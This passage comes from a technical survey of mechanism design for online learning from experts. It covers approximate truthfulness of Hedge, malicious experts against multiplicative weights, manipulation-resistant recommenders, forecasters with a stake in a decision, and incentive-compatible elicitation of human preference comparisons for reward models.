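Follow the Perturbed Leader, which adds random noise to each expert's total, can achieve a similar result. With Laplace noise, it is the same as Report Noisy Max, a standard tool in differential privacy. Frongillo and colleagues prove that it is $\gamma$-approximately truthful when the noise has scale $4/\gamma$. Keeping reports within 0.01 of beliefs therefore takes noise of typically around 400 points, where a perfect forecast earns one point.

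An expert's incentive to gamble depends on the shape of the noise as well as its size. Extra score helps an expert only if it changes whether the expert wins. Under Laplace noise with scale $s$, falling one more point behind multiplies the chance of this by at least $e^{-1/s}$, however far behind the expert already is. Extra score is therefore worth nearly the same after either outcome. Under normally distributed noise, each further point reduces the chance by a larger factor than the last. For an expert who is far behind, extra score may be worth much more after one outcome than after the other, so the expert can gain by gambling. Frongillo and colleagues could not extend their proof to normal noise.

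### Belief regret

If every report is within $4\eta$ of the belief, false reports add at most $8\eta T$ to the learner's belief regret under squared error. The standard regret bound that Frongillo and colleagues use is $2\eta T+\ln K/\eta$, and the total is

$$10\,\eta T+\frac{\ln K}{\eta}.$$

Setting $\eta=\sqrt{\ln K/(10T)}$ gives belief regret of at most $2\sqrt{10\,T\ln K}$. With ten experts and 100,000 rounds, this is about 0.030 per round, roughly three times the bound of $2\sqrt{T\ln K}$ for honest experts. The sharper limit of $\eta/2$ on the distortion reduces the belief regret bound to $2\sqrt{2T\ln K}$, or about 0.014 per round.

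A learner that averages the reports can reach a faster rate of $O(\ln K)$ with honest experts, but this rate depends on keeping $\eta$ constant. If experts are strategic, their reports may then differ from their beliefs by a constant amount, so the bound on belief regret grows in proportion to $T$. These results do not show that the learner can reach the faster rate with strategic experts.

### How many events a contest needs

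A contest can also use Hedge just once, after all the events, to choose a winner. Frongillo and colleagues measure accuracy as 1 minus the average squared distance between a forecaster's beliefs and the true probabilities. With $\eta=\varepsilon/40$, Hedge needs at most $200\ln(2K/\delta)/\varepsilon^2$ events to choose a winner whose accuracy is within $\varepsilon$ of the best forecaster's with probability at least $1-\delta$.

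The proof divides $\varepsilon$ into five equal parts. Two parts allow for false reports by the best forecaster and by a worse one, two for luck in their scores, and one for Hedge's random choice of winner. With the sharper limit on false reports and an uneven division of $\varepsilon$, the same proof works with $\eta=\varepsilon/6$ and a constant of 18 in place of 200.

The table compares the bounds for 100 forecasters, $\varepsilon=0.1$ and $\delta=0.05$.

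| Method | Reports | Sufficient number of events | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest total score | Assumed honest | $2\ln(K/\delta)/\varepsilon^2$ | 1,520 |
| Hedge, published bound | Within $\varepsilon/10$ of beliefs | $200\ln(2K/\delta)/\varepsilon^2$ | 166,000 |
| Hedge, sharper bound | Within $\varepsilon/12$ of beliefs | $18\ln(2K/\delta)/\varepsilon^2$ | 15,000 |
| ELF | Honest | $20(K-1)\ln(K/\delta)/\varepsilon^2$ | 1.5 million |

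(For ELF, the published theorem has a constant of 5, but its proof supports only 20.)

Frongillo and colleagues also prove that every method needs on the order of $\log K/\varepsilon^2$ events, even if it is given all the forecasters' beliefs. Hedge matches this rate, so they write that there is "no price of strategic behavior". In an actual contest, however, needing 10 or 100 times as many events is a serious drawback. Even if every possible pairing had been played in Kaggle's 2017 basketball contest, the published bound would guarantee only that the winner's accuracy was within 0.93 of the best, on a scale from 0 to 1. The sharper bound would give 0.28, and choosing the highest score from honest reports would give 0.09. With twelve or fewer forecasters, ELF's bound is lower than Hedge's published one.

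### Other losses and other beliefs

Frongillo and colleagues prove their theorems only for squared error, but expect them to extend to other proper losses with enough curvature. The limit on the distortion does extend. Under any smooth proper loss, raising a report of $p$ slightly improves the score if the event happens and worsens it if it doesn't, with the two effects in the ratio $1-p$ to $p$. The condition for the best report is therefore the same as under squared error. The regret bound also requires that a small change in a report never changes its loss by much.

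Their model assumes immutable beliefs, which Komiyama and colleagues call a weaker basis for truthfulness than belief independence. But the argument for Hedge needs only belief independence. Within a round, rivals' scores can differ between the two outcomes by at most 1, even if the expert thinks a rival already knows the outcome, so the limits on $v_1/v_0$ and on the distortion stay the same.

Correlation between rounds is a more serious problem. *Forecasting Competitions with Correlated Events* (2023) shows that Follow the Regularized Leader remains approximately truthful when events are correlated within blocks but not between them. The guarantee weakens as the blocks grow, because one outcome then carries information about many scores. For a block of $B$ events, the calculation above limits the distortion to $B\eta/2$. If 50 state elections form one block and $\eta=0.0025$, the limit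 is about 0.06.

The guarantee can fail completely if rivals react to earlier outcomes. Suppose two experts compete for a final prize, and the first believes every event has a probability of 0.5. The rival plans to report 0.5 in every later round if the first event happens, and 0 if it does not. If the event does not happen, the first expert will be well ahead anyway, so extra score from round 1 is worth more if the event happens. With Frongillo and colleagues' learning rate, the best first report is about 0.60 when 400 rounds remain and about 0.80 when 1,600 remain. Under the $4\eta$ limit, these reports would differ from 0.5 by at most 0.05 and 0.03.

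Frongillo and colleagues leave such plans out of their model and conjecture that approximate truthfulness would still hold if they were included. The example shows that it does not hold with the same $\gamma$. But the example involves only one distorted report, so the regret bound might still hold. Under Hedge, the rival from the previous section, whose skill depends on the first outcome, distorts the first report by the same amount.

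### Effort and weak incentives

Because the best report is slightly false, experts still have some reason to study their rivals. Frongillo and colleagues suggest discouraging this with a smaller $\eta$, which requires a longer contest. Under fixed beliefs, the best lie raises an expert's chance of selection by at most about $\eta^3/16$ per report. In the contest with 166,000 events, lying optimally on every event would raise the chance of winning by less than 0.0002, worth under $2 if the prize is $10,000. In the shorter contest, with 15,000 events and a higher $\eta$, it would be worth up to about $43. Experts who knew these figures would have little reason to study their rivals, but those who didn't might still do so.

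An expert loses equally little by misreporting. In the longer contest, a report 0.1 away from the expert's belief lowers the chance of winning by at most about 0.000006, or 6 cents of expected prize money. By the theorem, an expert who cares only about the prize would not make such a report, but a small outside reward could outweigh the loss, as it could under WSU.

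## Experts who want to change the outcome

The truthful algorithms in the earlier sections assume that experts want only weight, but an expert may also care what the learner does with the forecasts. A malicious expert, such as a competitor or a vandal, wants to maximize the learner's total loss. An influence-seeking expert wants to push the prediction or decision in a chosen direction, regardless of accuracy. Examples may include a company that forecasts the effects of a regulation or a rater who pushes their own preferences. Both kinds of expert want weight only as a means of affecting the learner.

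No-regret algorithms limit the total damage that these experts can do. They don't control which questions the damage falls on.

### Earning weight and spending it

Suppose ten experts start with equal weights under WSU, which makes truthful reporting the best strategy for experts who want more weight. The learning rate $\eta$ is tuned for 1,000 rounds (about 0.048). Nine experts know nothing and always report 0.5. The tenth always knows whether an event has probability 0.2 or 0.8 and reports that probability honestly. This expert's average squared error is 0.16, compared with 0.25 for the others, and after 1,000 rounds the expert typically holds about 0.89 of the weight.

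All ten experts believe that the event has probability 0.2, but the tenth wants the learner to predict a high number and reports 1. If the learner uses the weighted average of the reports, it predicts about 0.91 instead of 0.20. The lie lowers the tenth expert's expected share only from 0.893 to 0.890.

WSU is working as designed here, because an honest report would have given the expert a larger expected share. Truthfulness guarantees that a lie costs some weight, but not that it costs more than the expert gains from it elsewhere. To compare the two, suppose that holding all the weight in the next round is worth 1 to an expert, and that moving the learner's prediction from 0 to 1 is worth $\beta$. An expert with share $\pi$ and belief $b$ then chooses the report $p$ that maximises

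$$\beta\,\pi\,p-\eta\,\pi(1-\pi)(p-b)^2.$$

The first term is the value of the influence and the second is the expected loss of share under WSU. The best report is higher than the belief by

$$p-b=\frac{\beta}{2\eta(1-\pi)},$$

or 1 if that is lower. With $\beta=0.01$, the tenth expert would have exaggerated by about 0.12 in the first round, when every share was 0.1. With a share of 0.89, the same motive is strong enough to justify reporting 1. The exaggeration also grows as $\eta$ falls, so the low learning rates that suit a long series make it cheaper to lie on any single question. An expert who values weight in many later rounds has more to lose, but that deterrent fades as the series nears its end.

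Changing how the weights are updated cannot solve this problem by itself. Until the decisive question, the tenth expert behaves exactly like an honest expert with the same knowledge, so any algorithm that bases weights on past reports and outcomes must give both the same weight.

### Malicious experts against multiplicative weights

*Optimal Adversarial Policies in the Multiplicative Learning System with a Malicious Expert* (Etesami, Kiyavash and colleagues, 2020) studies a learner with two experts who start with equal weights. The honest expert predicts each outcome correctly with probability $\mu$. The malicious expert knows each outcome and chooses to report it or its opposite. The learner predicts the weighted average of the two reports, and its loss is the absolute error. Each time an expert is wrong, the learner multiplies that expert's raw weight by a fixed factor $\epsilon$ between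 0 and 1.

If the malicious expert's share is $\rho$, the learner's loss and the change in that share are as follows.

| Malicious expert | Honest expert right | Honest expert wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Lies | Loss $\rho$, share falls | Loss 1, share unchanged |
| Tells the truth | Loss 0, share unchanged | Loss $1-\rho$, share rises |

Etesami and colleagues first consider a malicious expert who must decide in advance when to lie. They prove that lying in every round is then optimal to within a factor of $1+O(\sqrt{\ln N/N})$ over $N$ rounds. They take this as a sign that multiplicative weights is not robust, since a naive attacker does almost as much damage as a clever one. But the damage is small, because an expert who always lies soon has almost no weight. With $\epsilon=0.5$, the learner's expected total loss exceeds the honest expert's by less than 1.3, however many rounds there are.

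A malicious expert who can react to past rounds can do more damage. Etesami and colleagues show how to compute the best adaptive strategy in $O(N^3)$ steps. *Malicious Experts versus the Multiplicative Weights Algorithm in Online Prediction* (Bayraktar, Poor and Zhang, 2020) proves that, in the long run, such an expert can push the learner's average loss per round above $1-\mu$, the honest expert's error rate, but not above $1-\mu^2$.

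The lower bound uses a simple strategy. The malicious expert lies when their share of the total weight is one half. Once a lie has lowered that share, they tell the truth until the honest expert makes a mistake, which restores it to one half. With $\mu=0.9$ and $\epsilon=0.5$, the share alternates between 1/2 and 1/3.

- At 1/2, where the malicious expert spends a tenth of the rounds, the learner's expected loss is $0.1+0.9\times\tfrac12=0.55$.
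- At 1/3, it is only $0.1\times\tfrac23=0.067$.

The average is 0.115 per round, compared with 0.1 for a learner that simply follows the honest expert.

The upper bound comes from a recursion. The malicious expert gets the best total over $N+1$ rounds by either lying or telling the truth now, whichever is better, and then getting the best total over the remaining $N$ rounds. Bayraktar and colleagues rescale this recursion as $N$ grows and obtain a partial differential equation, whose solution gives $1-\mu^2$, or 0.19 in the example. In the rescaled version, the learner completely trusts whichever expert is ahead. The malicious expert can therefore have full weight when lying and none when telling the truth, which is not possible with a real update.

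A direct calculation closes the gap. Any weight that the malicious expert loses by lying has to be won back by telling the truth while the honest expert is wrong. Each such pair of steps adds to the learner's expected loss exactly the difference between the two shares involved. Starting from equal weights, that difference is largest between one half and the next share down. The simple strategy is therefore the best one in the long run, and the learner's average loss is

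$$1-\mu+\mu(1-\mu)\,\frac{1-\epsilon}{2(1+\epsilon)}.$$

The extra loss is smaller when the penalty is milder. With $\epsilon=0.99$ it is about 0.0002 per round, because a single lie then hardly changes the share, and the malicious expert cannot have much more weight when lying than when telling the truth.

Bayraktar and colleagues conclude that multiplicative weights "cannot resist the corruption of malicious experts", but this holds only if the learning rate stays fixed. They also show that Hedge with a rate of $\sqrt{8\ln 2/t}$ in round $t$ brings the average loss back to $1-\mu$, the honest expert's average loss. Their proof is the ordinary regret bound, which does not require honest reports. Over 10,000 rounds, the bound limits the learner's expected loss to about 118 more than the honest expert's 1,000.

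### Regret as a cap on damage

The same argument works for any number of malicious experts, even if they collude. If one expert in the group is honest, the learner's expected loss is at most that expert's loss plus $2\sqrt{T\ln K}$. With one honest and nine malicious experts, the extra loss over 100,000 rounds is at most about 960, or less than 0.01 per round. With 999 malicious experts instead of nine, the limit rises only to about 1,660.

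This guarantee is weak if the honest expert is inaccurate, and it limits only the learner's total error. A total of 960 is small compared with 100,000, but it allows the learner to be completely wrong on 960 questions, and the attackers can choose which ones.

Suppose only 100 of the 100,000 questions matter. The nine malicious experts forecast as well as the honest one on all the others, so together they keep 0.9 of the weight. On the 100 important questions, all ten experts report certainty, but only the honest one is right. Under multiplicative weights with the usual learning rate of about 0.005, each lie lowers the liars' raw weights by only half a per cent. A learner that selects one expert at random follows a liar on about 88 of the 100 important questions. Its regret is also about 88, far below the limit of 960, so the attack is consistent with the guarantee.

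A learner that knows in advance which questions matter can do better by giving them more weight in the losses. Suppose it counts an ordinary question as one hundredth of an important one and raises the learning rate to about 0.14 to match. The regret proof then uses the sum of the squared importances, which is about 110 instead of 100,000, and limits the extra loss to about 32 important questions. The attack above would succeed on only about 15. The guarantee on ordinary questions becomes looser because they now count for little.

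Weighting the losses cannot protect the learner on a single decisive question, because the liars hold 0.9 of the weight when the question arrives and the learner discovers the lie only after predicting. Weighting also doesn't help if only the attackers know which questions matter. An influence-seeking expert who cares about one election or one product launch is therefore harder to defend against than a malicious expert who wants the learner to fail as often as possible.

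### The Influence Limiter

Recommender systems face both kinds of attack, and an attacker can often create many accounts. In 2007, people could pay to have articles rated highly on the news site Digg. In *The influence limiter*, Resnick and Sami (2007) designed an algorithm that limits the harm from such attacks without using payments or assuming that any particular share of raters is honest.

The algorithm handles recommendations to one target user, or to a group who all see the same recommendations. Raters rate an item in sequence, and the system updates its prediction of how much the target will like it after each rating. If the target later rates the item, the system can measure how much each rater's contribution reduced or increased the prediction error. Each rater starts with a small credit, $c/n$, and these effects are added to or subtracted from it. The algorithm limits a rater's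 influence on the next item so that the most harm they could do never exceeds their current credit.

One way to do this is to move the prediction only a fraction $\phi$ of the distance the rating would normally move it. If the loss is convex and lies between 0 and 1, this can raise the loss by at most $\phi$. The system can therefore set $\phi$ to the rater's credit, capped at 1. A rater with a credit of 0.2 can then move the prediction at most a fifth of the usual distance.

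No account can do more than $c/n$ of net harm, so an attacker with $n$ accounts can do at most $c$ in total, under mild technical conditions on the attack. Resnick and Sami call a system with this property $(n,c)$-robust. Unlike a regret bound, $c$ does not grow with the number of items. However, the benchmark is less demanding, because it is the predictions the system would have made without the attacker's ratings rather than those of the best rater.

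The drawback is that the system initially uses little of what honest newcomers know. Suppose a rater with full influence would reduce the error by 0.1 on every item. A credit of $\phi$ allows at least a fraction $\phi$ of that reduction, so the credit grows by at least 10 per cent per item. With $c=1$ and $n=1{,}000$, it starts at 0.001 and reaches 1 after about 73 items. By then, the system has missed a total error reduction of about 6.2. A less informative rater would take longer to gain full influence, but the system would miss less on each item. In general, the total loss is $O(\log(n/c))$ per honest rater, so preparing for a million fake accounts instead of a thousand only about doubles the loss.

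Resnick and Sami (2008) prove in *The information cost of manipulation-resistance in recommender systems* that every $(n,c)$-robust system must lose at least this much, up to a constant factor, in the worst case. Their proof uses attackers who rate at random. Suppose an informed rater always knows whether the target will like an item. Among 1,000 fake raters who toss coins, about one will be right on the first ten items by luck, so a system that gives full influence to anyone with ten correct ratings will trust some of the guessers. A robust system has to wait for on the order of $\log(n/c)$ ratings before it can safely tell the informed rater from the lucky ones, and it ignores useful information in the meantime. If an attacker can create unlimited accounts, a robust system has to ignore honest raters altogether.

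As Resnick and Sami explain in *Manipulation-Resistant Recommender Systems through Influence Limits*, a rater who wants as much influence as possible should rate honestly, because accurate ratings earn credit. But the guarantee limits only net harm, so a rater can still earn credit honestly and then use it to mislead. If the tenth expert in the earlier example lowered the squared error by 0.09 on each of 1,000 questions, they would earn a credit of about 90. They could then mislead with full influence on the decisive question and on dozens more, and their net effect would still be positive.

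The measure of harm is also myopic, because it counts only the immediate change in the prediction and not how a false rating may distort predictions made after later ratings arrive. Resnick and Sami consider this distortion a more serious threat in recommender systems than in prediction markets, because an attacker who knows the recommendation algorithm can work out the later effects. *Provably manipulation-resistant reputation systems* (Christiano, 2016) proposes a system with a correctness guarantee that holds even if most users are malicious.

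### Experts with a stake in the decision

If the learner knows what an expert wants, it can try to cancel the expert's motive to misreport directly. *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts* (Boutilier, 2011) considers a mayor choosing between a park and a banquet hall for a ceremony. She asks the local weather forecaster for the chance of rain and will book the hall if that chance is at least some threshold. The forecaster is related to the hall's owner and gains if the mayor books it.

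Suppose the threshold is 0.5, the forecaster gains $100 from a booking, and the mayor pays $1,000 × (1 − squared error). A forecaster who believes 0.4 loses only $10 in expected pay by reporting 0.5 and gains $100 from the booking. The forecaster benefits from lying at any belief between about 0.18 and 0.5, since the expected loss of pay reaches $100 at 0.18. Although the scoring rule is proper, the gain from the booking means that the forecaster's total reward does not always favor honest reporting.

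Boutilier solves this by subtracting the expert's gain from the payment. If the mayor deducts $100 whenever she books the hall, the forecaster's total reward is again the squared-error score, and honesty is optimal. Boutilier proves that every payment rule that makes honesty optimal is a proper score minus the expert's own utility from the decision taken. The mayor doesn't have to reveal her threshold, because she can announce the score and promise to make the right deduction for whichever venue she chooses.

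Because of the deduction, the expert may prefer not to take part. A forecaster who expects the mayor to book the hall anyway can stay silent and keep the $100. To prevent this whatever the expert expects, the total reward for an honest forecast must be at least the expert's expected utility from their favourite decision. In the worst case, the decision maker must pay the full difference in utility between the expert's most and least favoured decisions. Boutilier therefore recommends consulting experts who have little stake in the decision or whose interests are close to the decision maker's, unless the decision maker can require them to forecast.

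Several interested experts can cost the organiser even more. In an ordinary market scoring rule, experts revise a shared forecast one after another. Each pays the previous expert's score, so the organiser pays only the last expert's score. Boutilier shows that interested experts may refuse to join such a market, because an expert who already likes the current decision might gain more by leaving the forecast alone. The organiser may then have to compensate every expert who takes part.

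### When the stake is unknown

Setting the deduction requires knowing how much the expert gains. If the mayor believes the forecaster gains $90 when the true figure is $100, the forecaster still has $10 to gain from changing the decision. The forecaster lies only when their belief is less than 0.1 below the threshold, because $1,000\times0.1^2=10$. More generally, Boutilier shows that if the decision maker knows the expert's utility for each decision and outcome to within $\delta$, the expert can gain at most $2\delta$ by lying. The remaining lies also do limited harm, because they change the decision only when the expert's belief is close to the threshold, where the decision maker is nearly indifferent between the options.

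Randomising the decision can also reduce the size of the lies. With a fixed threshold, raising the report from 0.49 to 0.5 changes the decision, so the forecaster can gain by lying by as much as 0.32. Suppose the mayor instead books the hall with a probability equal to the reported chance of rain, and makes no deduction. Raising the report by $d$ gains the forecaster $100d$ and loses $1{,}000d^2$ in expected pay. The best lie is $d=0.05$, or less if the forecaster's belief is above 0.95. The drawback is that the mayor sometimes makes the wrong choice on purpose. If the reported chance of rain is 10 per cent, she still books the hall one time in ten.

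Boutilier suggests that a smooth random policy might restore exact honesty if the scoring rule penalizes lies near the threshold steeply enough. This seems too optimistic when the stake is unknown. The gain from a small lie is proportional to its size, so exact honesty would require a penalty at least proportional to that size for every belief near the threshold. But under any proper scoring rule, the penalty for a small lie is at most of quadratic order in its size at almost every belief, so some lie remains profitable.

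Wüthrich, York and Parkes (2023) prove a general result of this kind. If an agent has a private interest in the decision, no mechanism can guarantee truthful reports. The principal has to trade off how much reports influence the decision, how large a budget is available for payments, and how far agents can manipulate the result. In the mayor's case, the lie is

$$d=\frac{\text{stake}\times\text{influence}}{2\times\text{budget}}=\frac{100\times1}{2\times1{,}000}.$$

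Doubling the budget or halving the report's influence would halve the lie. Wüthrich and colleagues also show that the quadratic score, which is squared error with the sign reversed, minimises worst-case manipulation. Its penalty for a lie of a given size is the same whatever the expert believes. With the same budget, a rule with larger penalties at some beliefs would have smaller ones at others.

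The formula for the influence-seeking expert under WSU expresses the same trade-off. Influence is the expert's share $\pi$, and the "budget" is $\eta\pi(1-\pi)$, the factor that multiplies the squared size of the lie. As the expert's share approaches 1, their influence approaches its maximum and the budget approaches zero. A learner that rewards experts only with weight therefore has the weakest deterrent against lying by the experts with the most weight. Monetary payments could deter lying more strongly, but they would have to grow with the expert's influence and stake.

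### Options that the learner does not choose

Even an expert with no outside stake may want to influence a decision if the decision determines which forecast the learner can score. Boutilier credits Othman and Sandholm with the first formal treatment of this problem. Suppose a television company can produce one of two shows and asks an expert for each show's chance of success. The expert believes 0.6 for show A and 0.1 for show B. If the company always chooses the show with the higher reported chance, an honest expert gets A produced and has an expected squared error of $0.6\times0.4=0.24$. By reporting 0 for A and 0.1 for B, the expert gets B produced and has an expected error of only 0.09. The company then makes the wrong choice and can't check the false forecast for A, because A is never produced.

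Randomising the decision solves this problem exactly. The company gives each show at least a small chance of being chosen, then divides the chosen show's score by the probability of choosing it. That probability cancels in expectation, as in EXP3's loss estimates, so the expert's expected total is the sum of the two scores, however likely the company is to choose each show. The expert therefore does best by reporting honestly on both. Wang and Pfeiffer (2021), in *Securities Based Decision Markets*, note that decision markets built on scoring rules have proven incentives for truthful forecasts, and they design a version in which participants trade securities.

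This method again leads to some wrong decisions and volatile payments. If the company chooses the less promising show 5 per cent of the time, it has to multiply the score by 20 when it does. A smaller probability would mean fewer bad shows but larger multipliers. The method also assumes that the expert cares only about the score. If the expert owns shares in the studio that would make show B, the company has to deal with that stake separately.

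## Asking for a choice or asking for a probability

In the earlier theorems, each expert can report any probability between 0 and 1. People who rate a language model's answers usually read two answers and pick the better one. This takes less effort than reporting a probability but doesn't show how sure the rater is. The learner can infer some of that confidence from the pattern of many choices, or by asking different questions, but raters who want to influence the model can then gain by overstating their preferences.

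### What a yes-or-no report reveals

Suppose a rater believes with probability $b$ that answer A is better than answer B, and can report only "A" or "B". A symmetric score gives one reward for a correct choice and a lower one for a wrong choice, whichever answer is better. Choosing A then has the higher expected score exactly when $b > 1/2$, so beliefs of 0.51 and 0.99 lead to the same report. Roughgarden and Schrijvers showed that absolute loss leads experts to report 0 or 1 even when they may report any probability. When the rater can report only "A" or "B", a proper loss can't prevent this, because the rater has no way to report 0.6.

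For a belief of 0.6, the expected squared loss is

$$0.6\times0.4^2+0.4\times0.6^2=0.24$$

if the rater reports the probability, and $0.4\times1^2=0.40$ if the rater reports A and the learner treats this as a forecast of 1. The gap is 0.16 every round. If the rater's beliefs are well calibrated, a learner that repeats these choices falls about 160 behind the beliefs over 1,000 rounds. Belief regret therefore grows linearly even though the rater is honest.

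Adding raters doesn't help if they all hold the same belief. If a hundred raters are each 60 per cent sure of A, they all vote for A, and the average vote is 1, not 0.6. When beliefs differ, the vote also depends on how widely they are spread. If beliefs are spread evenly between 0.4 and 0.8, 75 per cent of raters vote for A. If they are spread evenly between 0.2 and 1, only 62.5 per cent do, although the average belief is 0.6 in both cases.

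A learner that later observes which answer was better can correct part of the error. Suppose a rater is 60 per cent sure on half the questions and 90 per cent sure on the rest. The rater's choices are right 75 per cent of the time, so the learner can predict 0.75 for whichever answer the rater picks. This lowers the average squared loss from 0.25 to 0.1875, compared with 0.165 for the rater's actual beliefs. The remaining gap exists because the learner can't distinguish the confident choices from the doubtful ones.

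### The Bradley–Terry model

Developers usually fit reward models on the assumption that choices are partly random. In the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952, each answer has a reward $r$, and a rater prefers A to B with probability

$$\Pr[A\succ B]=\frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A}+e^{r_B}}=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_A-r_B)}}.$$

The chance of choosing A depends only on the reward gap. A gap of 0 gives a 50 per cent chance, 0.405 gives 60 per cent, and 2.197 gives 90 per cent. If 100 raters follow this model with a gap of 0.405, about 60 choose A and 40 choose B. The developer can estimate the gap from that split, even though no rater stated their confidence.

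Unlike the belief in the previous example, the 60 per cent here is how often raters choose A, not how likely they think A is to prove better. Raters who are 60 per cent sure that A is better and always pick the likelier answer choose A every time, so they don't follow the Bradley–Terry model.

Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues prove in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) that noisy comparisons of this kind contain more information than noiseless ones. With unlimited data, the choice frequencies reveal the sizes of the reward gaps, whereas noiseless choices reveal only the order of the options. They stress that this depends heavily on the exact form of the noise, and many other kinds of random error would not reveal the gaps.

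An example from *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) shows why a ranking of outcomes may not be enough to choose an action. A safe action always earns 0. A risky one has an even chance of winning some positive reward or losing 10. A rater who compares the outcomes without error always ranks the win first, the safe outcome second and the loss last. The risky action is worth −2.5 on average if the win is worth 5, and 2.5 if the win is worth 15, but the ranking is the same in both cases, so the learner can't tell from it which action to take.

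If raters always choose the likelier answer, their votes hide how sure they are and also mislead the Bradley–Terry model, which fits a unanimous vote with an infinite reward gap. *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation* (2024) examines this problem in direct preference optimization (DPO), a method that trains the language model on comparisons without a separate reward model. If people always prefer one of two answers, the fully trained model never gives the other. DPO penalizes moving away from the starting model, but the penalty only slows the approach to this result. Training on the votes of the 100 raters who were only 60 per cent sure would therefore stop the model from ever giving B.

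### Other explanations for a split vote

Even when choices are random, a 60–40 split doesn't determine how large the reward gap is. *Finding the Signal in the Spam* (2026) gives each rater a precision, which multiplies the gap in the Bradley–Terry formula. Only the product affects the choices, so a gap of 0.405 with a precision of 1 and a gap of 0.81 with a precision of 0.5 fit the data equally well. By convention, the paper rescales the rewards to a standard size and adjusts the precisions to match.

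Raters may also have habits, such as favouring the answer on the left. *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (2026) proves that if attention and habits can vary freely from pair to pair, any set of rewards is consistent with any set of choice frequencies. The 60–40 split could come from equally good answers and a habit that adds 0.405 to the log-odds of A. It could also come from raters who pay full attention and value B more by 1, but have a habit that adds 1.405 to the log-odds of A. Neither more data of the same kind nor a larger reward model can distinguish these explanations.

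### Randomly drawn thresholds

A different binary question can reveal confidence without relying on noise. The rater chooses between $20 if A proves better and a 70 per cent chance of $20. A rater who is 60 per cent sure that A is better takes the lottery, and one who is 80 per cent sure bets on A. The question separates beliefs at 70 per cent instead of 50 per cent, and changing the lottery's odds moves the dividing line.

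Healy (2020), in *Explaining the BDM—or Any Random Binary Choice Elicitation Mechanism—to Subjects*, describes how experimenters use this to find a person's exact belief. (BDM stands for Becker, DeGroot and Marschak, who introduced the underlying method in 1964.)

1. The experimenter shows a list of 100 such questions, with lotteries that run from a 1 per cent to a 100 per cent chance of $20.
2. The participant states the point at which they would switch from the bet to the lottery.
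3. The experimenter draws one question at random and pays out whichever option the participant's switch point implies.

A false switch point changes the participant's answers only to questions between the true and false points, and each changed answer gives them the worse option. Someone who believes 0.6 but switches at 0.7 makes a wrong choice with probability 0.1 and then loses about five percentage points of winning chance, for an average loss of 10 cents. In general, a report that is $\delta$ away from the belief lowers the chance of the prize by $\delta^2/2$, half the penalty under squared error. But a score paid in money makes honesty optimal only for risk-neutral people. As *Eliciting beliefs by paying in chance* explains, the threshold method, which Karni analysed in 2009, requires only that people prefer a higher chance of the larger reward.

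A developer could also ask each rater only one question from the list, chosen at random. If 100 raters believe 0.6 and each gets a separately drawn threshold, about 60 bet on A. The random thresholds play the same role as the noise in the Bradley–Terry model, but the developer knows their distribution because it drew them. The estimate from 100 raters is typically off by about five percentage points.

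The same question works when raters want weight instead of money. Under WSU, the learner could give a rater who bets on A a loss of 0 if the bet wins and 1 if it loses, and give a rater who takes a lottery with winning chance $x$ a loss of $1-x$. The honest choice always has the lower expected loss. But a rater who gets a high $x$ gets a low loss, so the weights depend partly on luck. Using the same $x$ for everyone removes this luck, but then raters who share a belief all give the same answer again.

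People don't always respond to these incentives as the theory predicts. Healy recounts an experiment by Holt and Smith in which reported beliefs were closest to the correct ones when participants saw the list of choices. However, Brown and Healy found that participants answered truthfully only when each question had its own screen, rather than all appearing on one. *Belief elicitation in the presence of naïve respondents* compared two forms of Karni's method, one where people state a probability and a "clock" version. The clock version was more accurate when enough participants were naive, partly because more people used the best strategy.

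### Asking for a choice and a confidence level

A developer might ask for both a choice and the rater's confidence in it. *Nondistortionary belief elicitation* (Pęski and Stewart, 2025) shows that paying for the confidence report can distort the choice. Suppose a rater has to pick the best of four answers and gives them probabilities of 0.4, 0.3, 0.3 and 0 of being best. The developer pays $1 for a correct choice and $2 × (1 − squared error) for the confidence report. Picking the first answer and honestly reporting 40 per cent confidence earns $1.92 on average. Picking the fourth answer and reporting zero confidence guarantees $2.00.

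The threshold method avoids this problem. With a $2 prize, a rater who has confidence $q$ in the chosen answer expects $1+q^2$ dollars from the confidence question, so both expected payments are highest when the rater picks the most likely answer. The confidence question now pays an expected $1.56 for the first answer and $1.00 for the fourth. Squared error also avoids the problem when there are only two answers, because being 60 per cent sure of A is the same as being 40 per cent sure of B.

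Pęski and Stewart also identify which questions allow honest answers without distortion. For a series of separate multiple-choice tasks, a developer can ask raters how many answers they expect to get right, but not how likely they are to reach a given score.

### Paying for agreement with other raters

All these payments require someone to find out which answer was better, which often isn't possible in RLHF. Healy knows of no strictly truthful way to elicit beliefs about events that nobody can check, and imagines that none exists. Payments can instead be based on other people's reports, but then honesty is a best choice only if the others are honest too.

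One such method, choice-matching, asks each person an uncheckable question along with a checkable one, and rewards accuracy on the second. It relies on people who answer the first question differently also having different beliefs about the second. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024) describes a trial in Warsaw that asked residents what they would pay for solar panels. Choice-matching raised the average stated amount, but respondents reported that it made the survey harder to understand. Nobody knew what residents would really have paid, so the trial couldn't show whether the answers were more truthful.

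Chen, Feng and Yu (2024), in *Carrot and Stick*, designed a payment specifically for comparisons. It uses three raters and a third answer, C:

- the rater to be paid compares A with B;
- a second rater compares C with B;
- a third rater compares C with A.

Each rater reports either the first or the second answer in their pair. The first rater receives 2 for matching the second rater's report and loses 2 for matching the third rater's.

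A rater who honestly prefers A has some evidence that A is strong and B is weak. That makes C more likely to beat B than to beat A, so the rater expects to agree more often with the second rater than with the third. Suppose all rankings of the three answers are equally likely at first. Raters put the best and worst answers in the right order 90 per cent of the time, and neighbouring answers 70 per cent of the time. Given a preference for A, the chance that C beats B is 0.58, and the chance that C beats A is 0.42. An honest report then earns 0.32 on average, while the opposite report loses 0.32. (Adding 2 to every payment would prevent losses. The paper suggests adding 1, which is too little.)

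Chen and colleagues prove that honesty is a strict equilibrium and that no equilibrium in which all raters use the same strategy pays more. If everyone ignores the answers and reports the first one, the average payment is zero. If everyone reports the opposite of what they think, they earn as much as honest raters, and the payment can't rule this out. The proof makes three main assumptions:

- Raters are similar in advance, so the chance of preferring one answer to another doesn't depend on who is asked.
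- Each rater's preference is an independent noisy draw.
- Preferences satisfy strong stochastic transitivity. If people tend to prefer A to B and B to C, they prefer A to C more reliably than either.

The Bradley–Terry model satisfies the last condition. Developers may have to collect extra comparisons to complete the triples, but never more than six times as many as they would otherwise need.

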